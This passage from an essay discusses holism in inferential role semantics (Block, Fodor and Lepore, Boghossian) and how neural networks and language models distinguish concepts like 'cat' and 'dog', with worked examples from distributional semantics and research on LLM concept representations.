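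In a later book, Fodor and Lepore argued that if the link to "dangerous" belongs to the meaning of "snake", then "Rattling snakes are dangerous" is analytic, which they found preposterous. Block answers that narrow contents can't be analytic because they aren't true or false. He borrows a case from the philosopher Stephen White, in which people on another planet use "water" for H2O, as we do, but water is very rare there and most of what they call "liquid" consists of slippery grains. Their sentence "Water is a liquid" is false and ours is true, but according to Block the two have the same narrow content. So the inference from "water" to "liquid" can help determine a narrow content without being guaranteed to lead to a truth.

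### Treating an inference as valid

In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, Boghossian (1993) does not dispute Block's view of compositionality, but he thinks inferential role semantics is plausible only if it leaves most inferences out. He therefore examines the other half of the dilemma, which argues that the only plausible way to leave inferences out is to keep only the analytic ones, but that there is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic, so there is no plausible way to leave inferences out.

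Boghossian's main objection is that Fodor and Lepore can't reject analyticity, because they believe there are facts about what words mean. If so, there are also facts about whether two words mean the same thing. Suppose "cat" and "kitty" mean the same thing for Maya. Then her inference from "this is a cat" to "this is a kitty" is valid because of meaning, so at least one inference is analytic. Fodor and Lepore might reply that Quine showed only that nobody can know analytic truths without relying on experience. Boghossian answers that conceptual role semantics never required anyone to know them without experience.

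Boghossian also distinguishes between treating an inference as valid and its being valid, which bears more directly on cats and dogs. Suppose a person means *dog* by "dog" only if she is prepared to infer "animal" from it. Then anyone who means *dog* must treat the inference as good, but it doesn't follow that the inference is good, let alone that meaning makes it good. An inference can therefore help fix a meaning without being analytic, and Boghossian thinks this holds for ordinary, world-involving content as well as for narrow content.

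This makes room for a position between Block's two extremes. A limited set of links could fix the meaning of "cat" even if some of them, such as the link to purring, have exceptions. But Boghossian doesn't specify which links belong to the set, and he says no defender of the theory has come close to doing so.

### Bruce, Walter and "grug"

So far, holism has looked like a view a theorist might be pushed into for lack of a better list of the inferences that count. In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) tries to derive it without assuming conceptual role semantics or any other theory of narrow content. He defines holism as the view that any substantial difference in the beliefs a person would express with a word requires a difference in what the word means.

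The argument is about the twins mentioned earlier, whom Block calls Bruce and Walter. In Bruce's part of their country, Ruritania, "grug" means beer, and in Walter's it means whiskey. At ten, each knows little more than that grug is a brownish liquid that makes grown-ups act funny and would be peculiar to drink with breakfast.

By twelve, Bruce knows that the grug drunk around him is cheap and comes in small cans. Walter knows that his is expensive, comes in litre bottles and knocks you out after one glass. Each has also learned how people use the word in the other part of the country, so each now has two words "grug":

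| | Bruce | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Word for beer | home "grug" | foreign "grug" |
| Word for whiskey | foreign "grug" | home "grug" |

It is tempting to argue that the boys' home words had the same content at ten and have different contents at twelve, so at least one has changed. But why think they differ at twelve? If the answer is that the boys have different beliefs, the argument has assumed that differences in belief between people make a difference to content, which is most of what it was supposed to prove. Block avoids this by comparing two words in one boy's head. He uses five premises:

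- Narrowness. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the body.
- Difference. If one person at one time has substantially different beliefs associated with two words, the words differ in narrow content for that person.
- Explanation. The main purpose of narrow content is to explain what people think and do.
- Incomplete understanding. Someone can have full mastery of a concept while knowing little about its object, as many people do with arthritis.
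- Inter/Intra. Sameness of narrow content between two people is the same relation as sameness of narrow content within one person.

The derivation then goes as follows:

1. At ten, Bruce's "grug" has the same narrow content as Walter's. The boys are internally alike, and by Incomplete understanding their ignorance doesn't stop the word from having a content.
2. At twelve, Bruce's home "grug" differs in narrow content from his foreign "grug", just as "beer" differs from "whiskey" for anyone who knows both drinks (by Difference).
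3. At twelve, Bruce's foreign "grug" has the same narrow content as Walter's home "grug". The boys believe the same things about whiskey, except about whose word "grug" is (by Narrowness and Explanation).
4. So at twelve, Bruce's home "grug" differs in narrow content from Walter's home "grug" (from 2 and 3, by Inter/Intra).
5. So at least one boy's home "grug" has changed its narrow content since he was ten (from 1 and 4). Nothing in the story favours one boy over the other, so both have changed.

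What the boys learned was quite ordinary. Block remarks that reading a newspaper can bring about this sort of change in a single sitting.

Discussing Putnam's earlier version of the story, Fodor suggested that a person's narrow concept of a thing changes only when they learn what it really is. This doesn't help here, because the twins learned about prices and containers, and neither learned that beer is made from malt or whiskey from a mash of grain.

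Step 3 is more delicate, because the boys are no longer exactly alike at twelve. If someone invades the part of Ruritania where "grug" means whiskey, Walter will worry about his house and Bruce won't. Block says this difference comes from the words "our" and "their", not from the content of "grug", since Walter thinks of "grug" as *our* word for whiskey and Bruce thinks of it as *their* word. That is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion. If every difference in belief changed the content of a word, this one would too, and step 3 would be false. So the argument can't support the extreme view that any difference in belief is enough to change content. It needs some differences not to matter, and Block's word "substantial" has to exclude those.

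The premise called Difference doesn't need holism either, although it connects content with beliefs. Block defends it by comparing a concept to a file. Someone who writes "is cute" and "is not cute" in one file will think and act incoherently, but someone who writes them in two different files won't. So within one person at one time, different files go with different contents, even if the same things are written in them. Block once knew that two different animals were called "panda" but knew nothing else that distinguished them. Step 2 therefore needs only that Bruce takes his two words to be about different things.

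This defence creates a problem for another premise, though. Field, who had independently worked out a similar argument, accepted that the argument was valid but rejected Inter/Intra. Within one person, having two files is enough for having two contents. But counting files can't settle whether Bruce's file matches Walter's, because the two boys have separate files in any case. When Block matches the boys' words for whiskey, he relies on what the files contain. So comparisons within one person and between people seem to depend on different facts.

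Block disagrees with Field, but admits that his own justification for Inter/Intra doesn't cover the comparison within one person at one time. He concludes that if there is only one kind of narrow content, it is holistic. If there are several kinds, one for each sort of comparison, then holism may be true but "loses its sting", because common-sense ideas about disagreement no longer apply to such specialised content. Readers who doubt that narrow content exists can take the argument as a reason to do without it.

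Field's side looks stronger, since "cats are not dogs" also distinguished Maya's two concepts without matching either to one of Tom's. If comparisons within one person and comparisons between people depend on different facts, we have no reason to expect the same relation to work for both, and the step from 2 and 3 to 4 fails.

### Living with holism

Even if the holist is right about narrow content, one way to explain how people can still disagree is to use reference to determine whether they are talking about the same thing. Block says that if Tom first asserts and then denies "Toads cause warts", we can treat him as denying what he asserted, because both sentences are about toads and warts, however much his narrow contents have changed. Architects classify bathtubs by size and shape while buyers classify them by price and expected life, and these classifications don't conflict.

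This means that Maya and Tom are thinking about the same subject, and that Maya is thinking about the same subject at six and at thirty. But it doesn't make their narrow contents the same or separate the concept of a cat from beliefs about cats.

According to Block, Quine, the philosopher Donald Davidson and Putnam respond more radically, by rejecting the distinction between disagreeing with someone and changing the subject. Putnam also argued that translation depends on subjective decisions about how to weigh different kinds of similarity. On this view, a theory shouldn't try to draw a line between the concept and mere belief. Block reports a dispute over whether meaning, understood this way, would still be useful to science.

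**Laws about any belief.** Psychology may not require shared concepts. Block offers this law: for any action and any goal, if someone wants the goal and believes the action is required for it, she will try to perform the action. Maya wants to keep her cat off the road and believes she has to shut the gate, so she tries to shut it. The law covers her and Tom even if no two people have ever had the same goal.

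It doesn't cover the generalization about the release of adrenalin, because that generalization mentions a particular belief. Block suggests that such generalizations aren't laws anyway, just as "Large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below" is true but isn't a law of physics. He grants Fodor and Lepore's point that any particular holistic state will be rare and short-lived, and compares such a state to the total state of a computer's memory.

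The general law meets none of the four demands, but it makes one less urgent, because psychology could have laws even if concepts were not the same across systems. The law still presupposes that concepts can be the same or different within one system. It applies to Maya only if the goal in her desire is the same as the goal in her belief.

Harman and Block proposed replacing "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity in meaning. On their view, if Maya accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it, the claim she rejects is at least very similar to the one she accepted.

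Block defends the move by comparing it with degrees of belief. Suppose Maya is 99% sure of each of a hundred unrelated claims. She should then be only about 37% sure that all hundred are true. If we can say only that she believes or disbelieves each claim, we have to say that she believes every one but disbelieves that they are all true, which sounds contradictory. Using degrees of belief removes this puzzle, and using degrees of similarity might do the same for the puzzle about disagreement.

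Unlike probability, similarity of meaning has no well-known rules so far. Block concedes that nobody had specifically suggested what its dimensions are or how they relate. Fodor and Lepore suspect that the arguments against a principled notion of sameness work equally well against similarity. They also ask what would happen to compositionality, and whether people only partly understand new sentences if meanings are only roughly alike.

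Measuring similarity also runs into the earlier problem of matching one person's words to another's. To count how many of Maya's beliefs about cats Tom shares, we first need to know which of his words match her "purr" and "whiskers". We don't need this matching if the measure uses something other than shared beliefs, such as distances between the embeddings in a network.

Judged by the four demands, degrees of similarity can distinguish a person's concepts of "cat" and "dog" if their beliefs about the two differ, but cannot distinguish "elm" from "beech" for someone who believes the same things about both. Between people, they replace sameness with closeness, which may be enough for ordinary disagreement. They do the same for sameness over time, although many small changes can add up to a large one. They do not separate the concept from mere belief.

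In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis suggested a different kind of tolerance. As Block explains the idea, something can satisfy a description of a role by fitting most of it. If three inferences are closely linked to a word, the word has the right meaning if it supports at least two of them.

Suppose the three inferences for "cat" are "is an animal", "probably purrs" and "probably chases mice". Maya accepts the first two, and Tom accepts the first and third. Each accepts two of the three, so they share the concept and can really disagree about whether cats purr. If Maya stops thinking that cats probably purr and starts thinking that they probably chase mice, she keeps her concept. But if Tom has only known terriers, he may think that dogs chase mice too. He then accepts two of the three inferences for "dog", so the rule counts his "dog" as a word for cats. Block mentions this danger that more than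 one thing will fit the definition.

A longer list makes such accidents less likely, but requiring only a bare majority can still leave two people with few inferences in common. If the list has a hundred inferences and each person needs 51 of them, two people can both qualify while agreeing on only two.

Under Lewis's rule, two people can share a concept, and one person can keep the same concept over time. The rule also separates concept from belief, because anything off the list is collateral information. But the rule sets only how much of the list a thinker must accept. Someone still has to choose what goes on the list, and whether "cat" and "dog" count as different concepts depends on that choice.

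**Regularities that explain the rest.** Paul Horwich, a philosopher who holds that meaning comes from use, offers a way to choose which regularities in a word's use constitute its meaning. People accept and reject a huge number of sentences containing the word. On Horwich's account, a few regularities in this behavior are basic because they help explain all the others, and these constitute the meaning. For "bachelor", the basic regularity is that people accept "The bachelors are the unmarried men". Their other uses of the word follow from this regularity and their other beliefs.

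This criterion depends on which facts about use explain which others, not on analyticity, and someone could in principle investigate those explanatory relations. If the use of "cat" has its own basic regularity, different from the one for "dog", the proposal meets all four demands. Maya and Tom would share the concept if they shared the regularity, and Maya would keep the concept as long as the regularity still explained her use of the word. Her belief about her uncle would be collateral, because it explains almost nothing about how she uses "cat".

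It is less clear what the basic regularity for "cat" could be. For "water", it may be something like people's readiness to apply the word to whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in seas and rivers. But someone might know water only as a drink that comes in bottles and still seem to mean *water* by the word. Horwich's theory can treat such people as exceptions who defer to other speakers. But then what gives the word its meaning for them is partly outside their heads, so it no longer counts as narrow content.

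The proposal also assumes that a few regularities explain most of how a person uses a word. That is plausible for "bachelor", but Maya's use of "cat" may come from hundreds of weak regularities about purring, whiskers, sofas and mice, where each contributes a little and none explains the others.

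## How does a neural network separate cats from dogs without definitions?

Hundreds of weak regularities would make a poor definition of "cat", but they may be enough to distinguish cats from dogs. Language models are a good test case because they learn from text, without a set of definitions, and the arithmetic for a small enough example fits on a page.

### Counting neighbours

The simplest way to get a vector for a word is to count the words around it. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with a toy table of how often three animal words turn up near three other words:

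| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. A common way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the rows have the same proportions and 0 when they have no neighbours in common. We multiply the two entries in each column, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) For "dog" and "cat" this gives

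(50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (91.9 × 48.2) ≈ 0.61.

The result is 0.21 for "dog" and "bird" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". By this measure, cats are closer to dogs than to birds, but clearly distinct from both.

Nearly all the distance between "cat" and "dog" comes from the "bark" column. Without it, their rows are (48, 2) and (50, 3), with a similarity of 0.9998, so the two words are about as hard to tell apart as they were using the analytic truths. Barking separates them even though the connection between barking and being a dog is contingent. Some dogs hardly ever bark, and "cat" occurs near "bark" four times, as it would in a story about a cat running away from a noisy dog.

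Counts also make role-preserving swaps harder. "Cats purr" and "dogs bark" could change places because each was on the list without a count. But the row for "dog" contains 77, 50 and 3, while the row for "cat" contains 48, 4 and 2, so relabelling the columns cannot turn one row into the other. Two words are much less likely to match in the strength of all their links than in which links they have.

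A real count model has a column for every word in its vocabulary. Its designers decide how many words on either side count as near, and whether to leave out words like "the", which occur near almost every word. They may replace raw counts with a score for how strongly two words are associated. Often they compress the table into fewer columns, so each column stands for a more abstract pattern instead of a word like "bark".

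### Learning by prediction

Since about 2013, researchers have mostly trained networks to produce the vectors instead of building them from counts. In one version of Word2vec, the network predicts a missing word, as in "The ___ licked its paws". Grindrod and colleagues describe a typical set-up with 10,000 input units (one for each word), a hidden layer of perhaps 300 units, and 10,000 output units.

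In each training step, the words around the gap activate their input units, the activity passes through the hidden layer, and the output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The training program then adjusts the connections slightly so that the missing word would score higher next time. After a great many sentences, the strengths of the 300 connections from the input unit for "cat" to the hidden layer serve as the vector for "cat".

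Another version, Skip-gram, reverses the task and predicts the neighbours from the word. This makes it easier to see why similar words get similar vectors. Training strengthens the match between the vector for "cat" and the vectors for words that occur near it, and weakens the match with other words. "Cat" and "dog" both move towards "paws" and "vet", which brings them closer together, but "cat" also moves towards "purr" and "dog" towards "bark", which separates them. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, quotes two researchers who gave this sort of explanation and called it "very hand-wavy". I think it is at least the right kind of explanation, and simpler networks allow a more exact one.

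Word2vec has a single vector for "bark", which has to cover both the dog and tree meanings. In real text, "bird" will sometimes appear near "bark" because the passage is about woodpeckers. Transformers handle this with self-attention, which replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors in the text around it.

To update "bark" in "the dog's bark", the network scores the vector for "bark" against the vector for each word in the phrase. Suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "dog's" and 1 for "bark". A standard function called softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 100%, here about 9% for "the", 67% for "dog's" and 24% for "bark". The new vector for "bark" is the average of the three words' vectors, using these weights. In "the birch's bark", the 67% could go to "birch's" instead, and the new vector would be nearer to the words about trees.

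During training, the network learns how to transform the vectors before comparing and mixing them, so a high score need not mean that two words are similar in meaning. A transformer runs many of these comparisons and mixings in parallel and repeats them over many layers. Grindrod and colleagues argue that the approach is still distributional at its core, because it starts from a vector that captures a word's distribution across a large body of text.

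### A thousand weak clues

Barking is strong evidence that an animal is a dog. Most regularities about cats are much weaker, and it isn't obvious that even many of them together could distinguish cats from dogs. Suppose each of n yes/no features holds of 55% of cats and 45% of dogs, and that the features are independent within each species, so learning that a cat has one feature doesn't change the probability that it has another. We have to guess from these features whether an animal is a cat or a dog, when the two are equally likely to begin with.

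With a single feature, we would be wrong 45% of the time. Each feature present multiplies the odds in favour of a cat by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each one absent divides them by the same amount. With 100 features, a typical cat has 55 and lacks 45, and the surplus of ten makes the odds about 7 to 1. With 1,000 features, the typical surplus is 100, and the odds are about 500 million to 1.

Not every cat is typical, so we also want the chance of a mistake. The best guess is always the species more likely to produce the features we see. The chance of error is therefore half the sum, over every possible list of features, of whichever is smaller, the list's probability for a cat or its probability for a dog. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Because the features are independent, the sum of these square roots splits into one factor for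 each feature:

√(0.55 × 0.45) + √(0.45 × 0.55) = √0.99.

Multiplying n of these factors together gives

chance of error ≤ ½ × 0.99^(n/2).

This bound on the chance of error is about 0.30 for 100 features and 0.003 for 1,000. The actual chance is lower, about 0.16 for 100 features and less than 0.001 for 1,000.

No single feature matters much, so exceptions do little harm. Losing one of the thousand features raises the bound by half a percent, whereas a definition of "bachelor" fails without "unmarried". The calculation also suits neural networks, because a unit's basic operation is to add up its weighted inputs. With suitable weights, that sum is the logarithm of the odds that the animal is a cat.

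### When the clues overlap

The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. Suppose the thousand features come in ten bundles of a hundred, and an animal has either all or none of the features in each bundle. We then have only ten clues and will be wrong about 38% of the time. Someone who treated each bundle as a hundred separate clues would also be far too confident.

Even slight correlations matter. If every pair of features has a correlation of r within each species, then for someone who simply counts features, n of them are worth about as much as

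n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0.01, a thousand features are worth about 91, and no number of them, however large, is worth more than 100. The chance of error then gets stuck at roughly 0.16. So it isn't enough for a network to have a vast number of regularities about cats. They also have to be different enough from one another.

Correlations between features can also help. For example, two features might each be present in half of all cats and half of all dogs, with every cat having both or neither and every dog having exactly one. Neither feature alone would help tell cats from dogs, but the two together would be enough. A unit that only adds up its inputs can't use this correlation, but a network with a suitable hidden layer can.

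### Features that travel together

The features of real animals are strongly correlated. Animals with feathers, for example, tend to have beaks and wings and to lay eggs. *A PDP approach to semantic cognition* calls this coherent covariation. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, models the mind with networks of simple units.) The paper proposes that children's first conceptual distinctions may come from such patterns. An infant may treat a cue as important because it varies together with many others, in which case nobody has to decide in advance which features count.

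*Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) developed this approach with simulations. In one, a network learned to predict the properties of various plants and animals. Its internal patterns first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one kind of bird from another. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explained this order by studying a simpler network. That network has a unit for each item, a hidden layer, and a unit for each property, and every unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

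Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a table of numbers into simpler layers called modes. Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Here is a similar table with a cat and a dog in place of the canary and the salmon:

| | grows | moves | has roots | purrs | barks | has acorns | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
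| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each mode has a value v for every item, a value u for every property, and an overall strength s. To recover an entry in the table, we multiply s, v and u within each mode and add up the results:

entry = s₁v₁u₁ + s₂v₂u₂ + s₃v₃u₃ + s₄v₄u₄.

The four modes of this table are:

| Mode | cat | dog | oak | rose | Strength |
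|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Cat or dog | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The mode that separates cats from dogs has property values of 0.71 for "purrs", −0.71 for "barks" and zero for everything else. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger because it accounts for more of the table. It covers moving, having roots and part of purring, because only animals purr.

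Saxe and colleagues show that a network with a hidden layer, starting with almost no knowledge, learns a mode of strength s in a time of about

(τ / s) × ln(s / ε),

where τ depends on the speed of learning and ε is the tiny strength that the mode has at the start. If ε is 0.001, the network learns what all four items share by about 3.0τ, the difference between animals and plants by 4.3τ, and the difference between cats and dogs by 6.9τ. A network without a hidden layer doesn't have the division by s, so it learns everything at nearly the same time, between 6.9τ and 7.9τ.

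Between 4.3τ and 6.9τ, the network has learned the two strongest modes but not yet the third, which separates cats from dogs. Each of the first two adds 0.25 to its predictions that a cat purrs and that a dog purrs, bringing both to 0.5. At this stage, the network's patterns for cat and dog are practically identical. The third mode then adds 0.5 for the cat and subtracts 0.5 for the dog. So the network's estimate that dogs purr rises to about 0.5 and then falls back to zero, though its training data contains no purring dogs.

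Saxe and colleagues derive the same rise and fall for a network's prediction that a salmon can fly. They compare this mistake to young children's claim that worms have bones, which probably no one taught them. A network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake.

### Finding a category without labels

The small table has no exceptions in it, and real regularities have plenty. Saxe and colleagues also calculate how much noise a network can tolerate before it fails to find a category at all. Suppose there are N_o items and N_f features in total, and a category consists of K_o of the items and K_f of the features. Within the category, an item has each feature with probability p. Everywhere else the probability is q. They define the coherence of the category as

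C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. Above 1, it learns the category better the higher C is.

One of their examples has 1,000 items and 1,600 features. If the first fraction in the formula is 1, a category of 40 items with 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can find it. With weak features, where p is 0.55 and q is 0.45, the fraction is only 0.04 and the same category has a coherence of about 0.05, so the network would miss it completely. But if the 40 items shared 800 of these weak features instead of 40, the coherence would be just over 1. Weak regularities can therefore be enough to form a category if there are very many of them.

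This is a stronger result than the calculation with a thousand clues, which assumed that somebody already knew which features favour cats. Finding that out seems to require knowing which things are cats, which in turn requires knowing which features matter. Saxe and colleagues show that the network avoids this circularity by learning both together.

Their theory is limited to networks whose units only add, and the researchers choose the properties in the table. If they listed only properties that cats and dogs share, the network would never tell the two apart.

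### Objects from their descriptions

Large language models are far more complicated than these networks, so the evidence about them has to come from experiments. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a reverse dictionary task. A model reads some descriptions, each followed by the right word, then has to supply the word for a new description. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B, an openly available model, produced exactly the right word for 79.5% of the new descriptions after one example and 89.5% after 24.

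A model could in principle name an object from its description by looking up stored pairs of descriptions and words. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave a model the target description with a false label, such as a random word. With no other examples, the model copied the false label. As they added correct pairs for other objects, it gave the right word more often. This is hard to explain if the model simply copies from its prompt.

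The researchers also examined the vector that the model forms just before it answers. For each object, they averaged the vectors of the other objects in each of 23 broad categories, such as animals and food, and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. This gave the right category for 90.6% of objects, compared with 77.9% for an older set of vectors that gives each word a single fixed meaning. The model's vectors also predicted people's ratings of traits such as how fast or dangerous an animal is, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 kinds of rating.

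The naming task is more relevant to Block's problem than the categories are. Cats and dogs are both animals, so a model could get every category right and still treat them as the same thing. To answer "cat" to one description and "dog" to another, it has to tell them apart. These descriptions may look like definitions, but the parts of a dictionary entry that separate "cat" from "dog" are usual traits, not analytic truths. Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily rely on these vectors during ordinary text generation.

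### The odd one out

Another approach uses only a model's choices, not its vectors. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a test in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object changes which similarities matter. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

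Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave about 4.7 million of these trios to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. Both models are now old. People had already judged the same trios. For each model and for people, the researchers then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices, and settled on 66.

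| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Many of the 66 dimensions were easy to label, for instance as related to animals, food or vehicles. Du and colleagues count 38 that both models share with people, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. People had dimensions for red, white and black, while neither model had any specifically for colour. ChatGPT's choices about an object usually depended on three to eight dimensions, while people's depended on seven to thirteen.

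These similarities depend a good deal on how the model is questioned. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared different ways of measuring how a language model organises objects. Distances based on features the model had verified accounted for 89% of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists. Distances based on the model's choices in trios of objects accounted for 82%, and those based on its direct ratings of how similar two things were accounted for only 32%. People's answers were much more consistent across tasks.

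That result is from 2023, and newer models may be more consistent, but Du and colleagues found something comparable. Similarities based on a model's choices correlated with similarities based on its internal vectors at 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for a model that also handles images, so we can't reliably infer a model's vectors from its choices.

The gap over colour also appears in other studies. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B was worst at predicting people's odd-one-out choices when those choices depended on colour or texture. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses and bodily movement, but not on features that involve them. This may not matter much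 for telling cats from dogs, because a network can learn that "purr" goes with "cat" without hearing a cat, just as someone deaf from birth can. But it does mean that two systems can both separate cats from dogs using rather different regularities.

### Apart, but which is which?

Musil imagines training a network on a text full of false sentences about cats, such as "Cats can fly" and "Cats are cetaceans". This network would easily separate "cat" from "dog", and would probably do so better than a network trained on the truth, because the false sentences make cats seem less like dogs. Yet Musil thinks we couldn't expect its representation of "cats" to be any good. That seems right, because a pattern can be far from the pattern for dogs without being a concept of cats.

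The numbers in the pattern don't define the concept either. Musil points out that training starts from random connections, so the vectors come out different each time. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, the solution determines the hidden layer's patterns only up to a rotation. We can rotate all the patterns together, adjust the outgoing connections to compensate, and leave every prediction unchanged.

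In the small table above, the patterns for cat and dog have the same length, so some rotation moves the cat's pattern to where the dog's was. Two networks could then make the same predictions about every animal and plant, while the numbers that stand for a cat in one stand for a dog in the other. This is the same problem as with the two animal shelters. A rotation preserves the distances between patterns and what each pattern leads the network to predict. If anything inside the network makes one pattern the concept of cats, it has to be relations like these.

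## Do a language model's internal states have conceptual roles?

What a pattern leads the network to predict looks like a conceptual role, but the distance between two patterns does not. For Block, the role of "cat" consists of causes and effects, such as the step from thinking that Felix is a cat to thinking that Felix is an animal. A distance doesn't cause anything. It is also the same in both directions, while the inference from "cat" to "animal" can't be reversed.

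Vectors can take part in one-way inferences because of the connections that use them, even though the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions. Suppose a very small network represents "cat" by the vector (1, 1) and "animal" by (1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. It also has an output unit for "breathes" that depends only on the first number, and one for "purrs" that depends only on the second. The vector for "cat" activates both units, but the vector for "animal" activates only "breathes". So whatever the network predicts of animals in general it also predicts of cats, but not the reverse.

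If a language model's internal states have conceptual roles, those roles are the effects the states have on one another and on what the model writes. Philosophers disagree about whether such effects are the right kind to count as conceptual roles.

### Stamps and coconuts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that some of a language model's internal states have conceptual roles. They were answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words. The octopus might talk fluently about coconuts, but it couldn't find one, because it has never connected any word with an object. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings.

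Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference, and often it doesn't seem to. There are no aphid-sized accordions and there couldn't be a perpetual motion machine, but we understand both phrases. Their most detailed example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps from clear glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody thinks of all these possibilities when learning the word, but we can still recognise them as stamps because their users would pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. When credit cards were introduced, it was obvious that people could buy stamps with them.

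On this view, a model has acquired part of the role of "postage stamp" if it assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to get them delivered. Models can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced the movement. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, its training data or what it was trained to do.

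"Postage stamp" is a convenient example because stamps have a purpose, and describing that purpose comes close to defining them. "Cat" has no similar near-definition. But Piantadosi and Hill don't restrict roles to analytic links, so purring and whiskers can contribute to the role of "cat" and separate it from the role of "dog". The familiar problem is that if every probable link counts, two models trained on slightly different text will never have quite the same roles.

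### Is similarity enough?

Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is geometric, such as the finding that distances between a model's vectors match people's judgements of similarity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that Block's roles involve complex patterns of inference among concepts, in something like a mental theory. They call it "debatable" whether similarities between vectors are enough for such roles.

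The small network above supports their caution. If we exchanged the connections to its two output units, the vectors and their similarity would stay the same, but the network would predict that all animals purr and that only cats breathe. Two systems can therefore have the same similarities between their vectors even though those vectors play different roles. This affects only part of Piantadosi and Hill's case, because they also rely on what models do, such as answering factual questions and continuing stories, tasks that require using several concepts together.

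There is also evidence of internal processes that similarity alone couldn't explain. If a text says that Felix is a cat and Rex is a dog, a reader has to keep each name with the right animal to work out which one purrs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes research which found that language models do this on some tasks by adding the same marker vector to their representations of a name and its attribute.

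The same survey raises two further doubts. The first is that Block's roles lead from sensory input to behaviour, and language models don't have either in any straightforward sense. A model trained only on text has no step from glimpsing whiskers to thinking that a cat is near, or from that thought to shutting the birdcage. At most, it has the part of the role that connects words to other words. This gap seems real but partial, and models that also take images have something closer to the first step.

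The other doubt is that models might only simulate inferential roles, without the "normative force" that real inferences have. Someone who believes that Felix is a cat *ought* to accept that he is an animal, whether or not she does. Block's version of the theory defines roles by what a thinker tends to do, so this isn't clearly an objection to it. It matters more for philosophers who think words get their meaning from the rules people hold one another to.

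### Definitions and facts learned alike

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a view of this kind, called inferentialism. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that it suits language models. They rely on his notion of a material inference, an inference that is good because of its content and needs no hidden premise. A logician might treat "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" as short for a longer argument that includes "All apples are fruit". Brandom follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in taking the short version to be complete.

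Material inferences can have exceptions. "I have twenty dollars, so I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback" is usually a good inference, but it fails if there is no bookshop nearby. So the step from "cat" to "probably purrs" can be a material inference, just as the step from "cat" to "animal" can. Arai and Tsugawa think models learn such inferences directly from patterns in text, since nobody programs the rules of logic into them.

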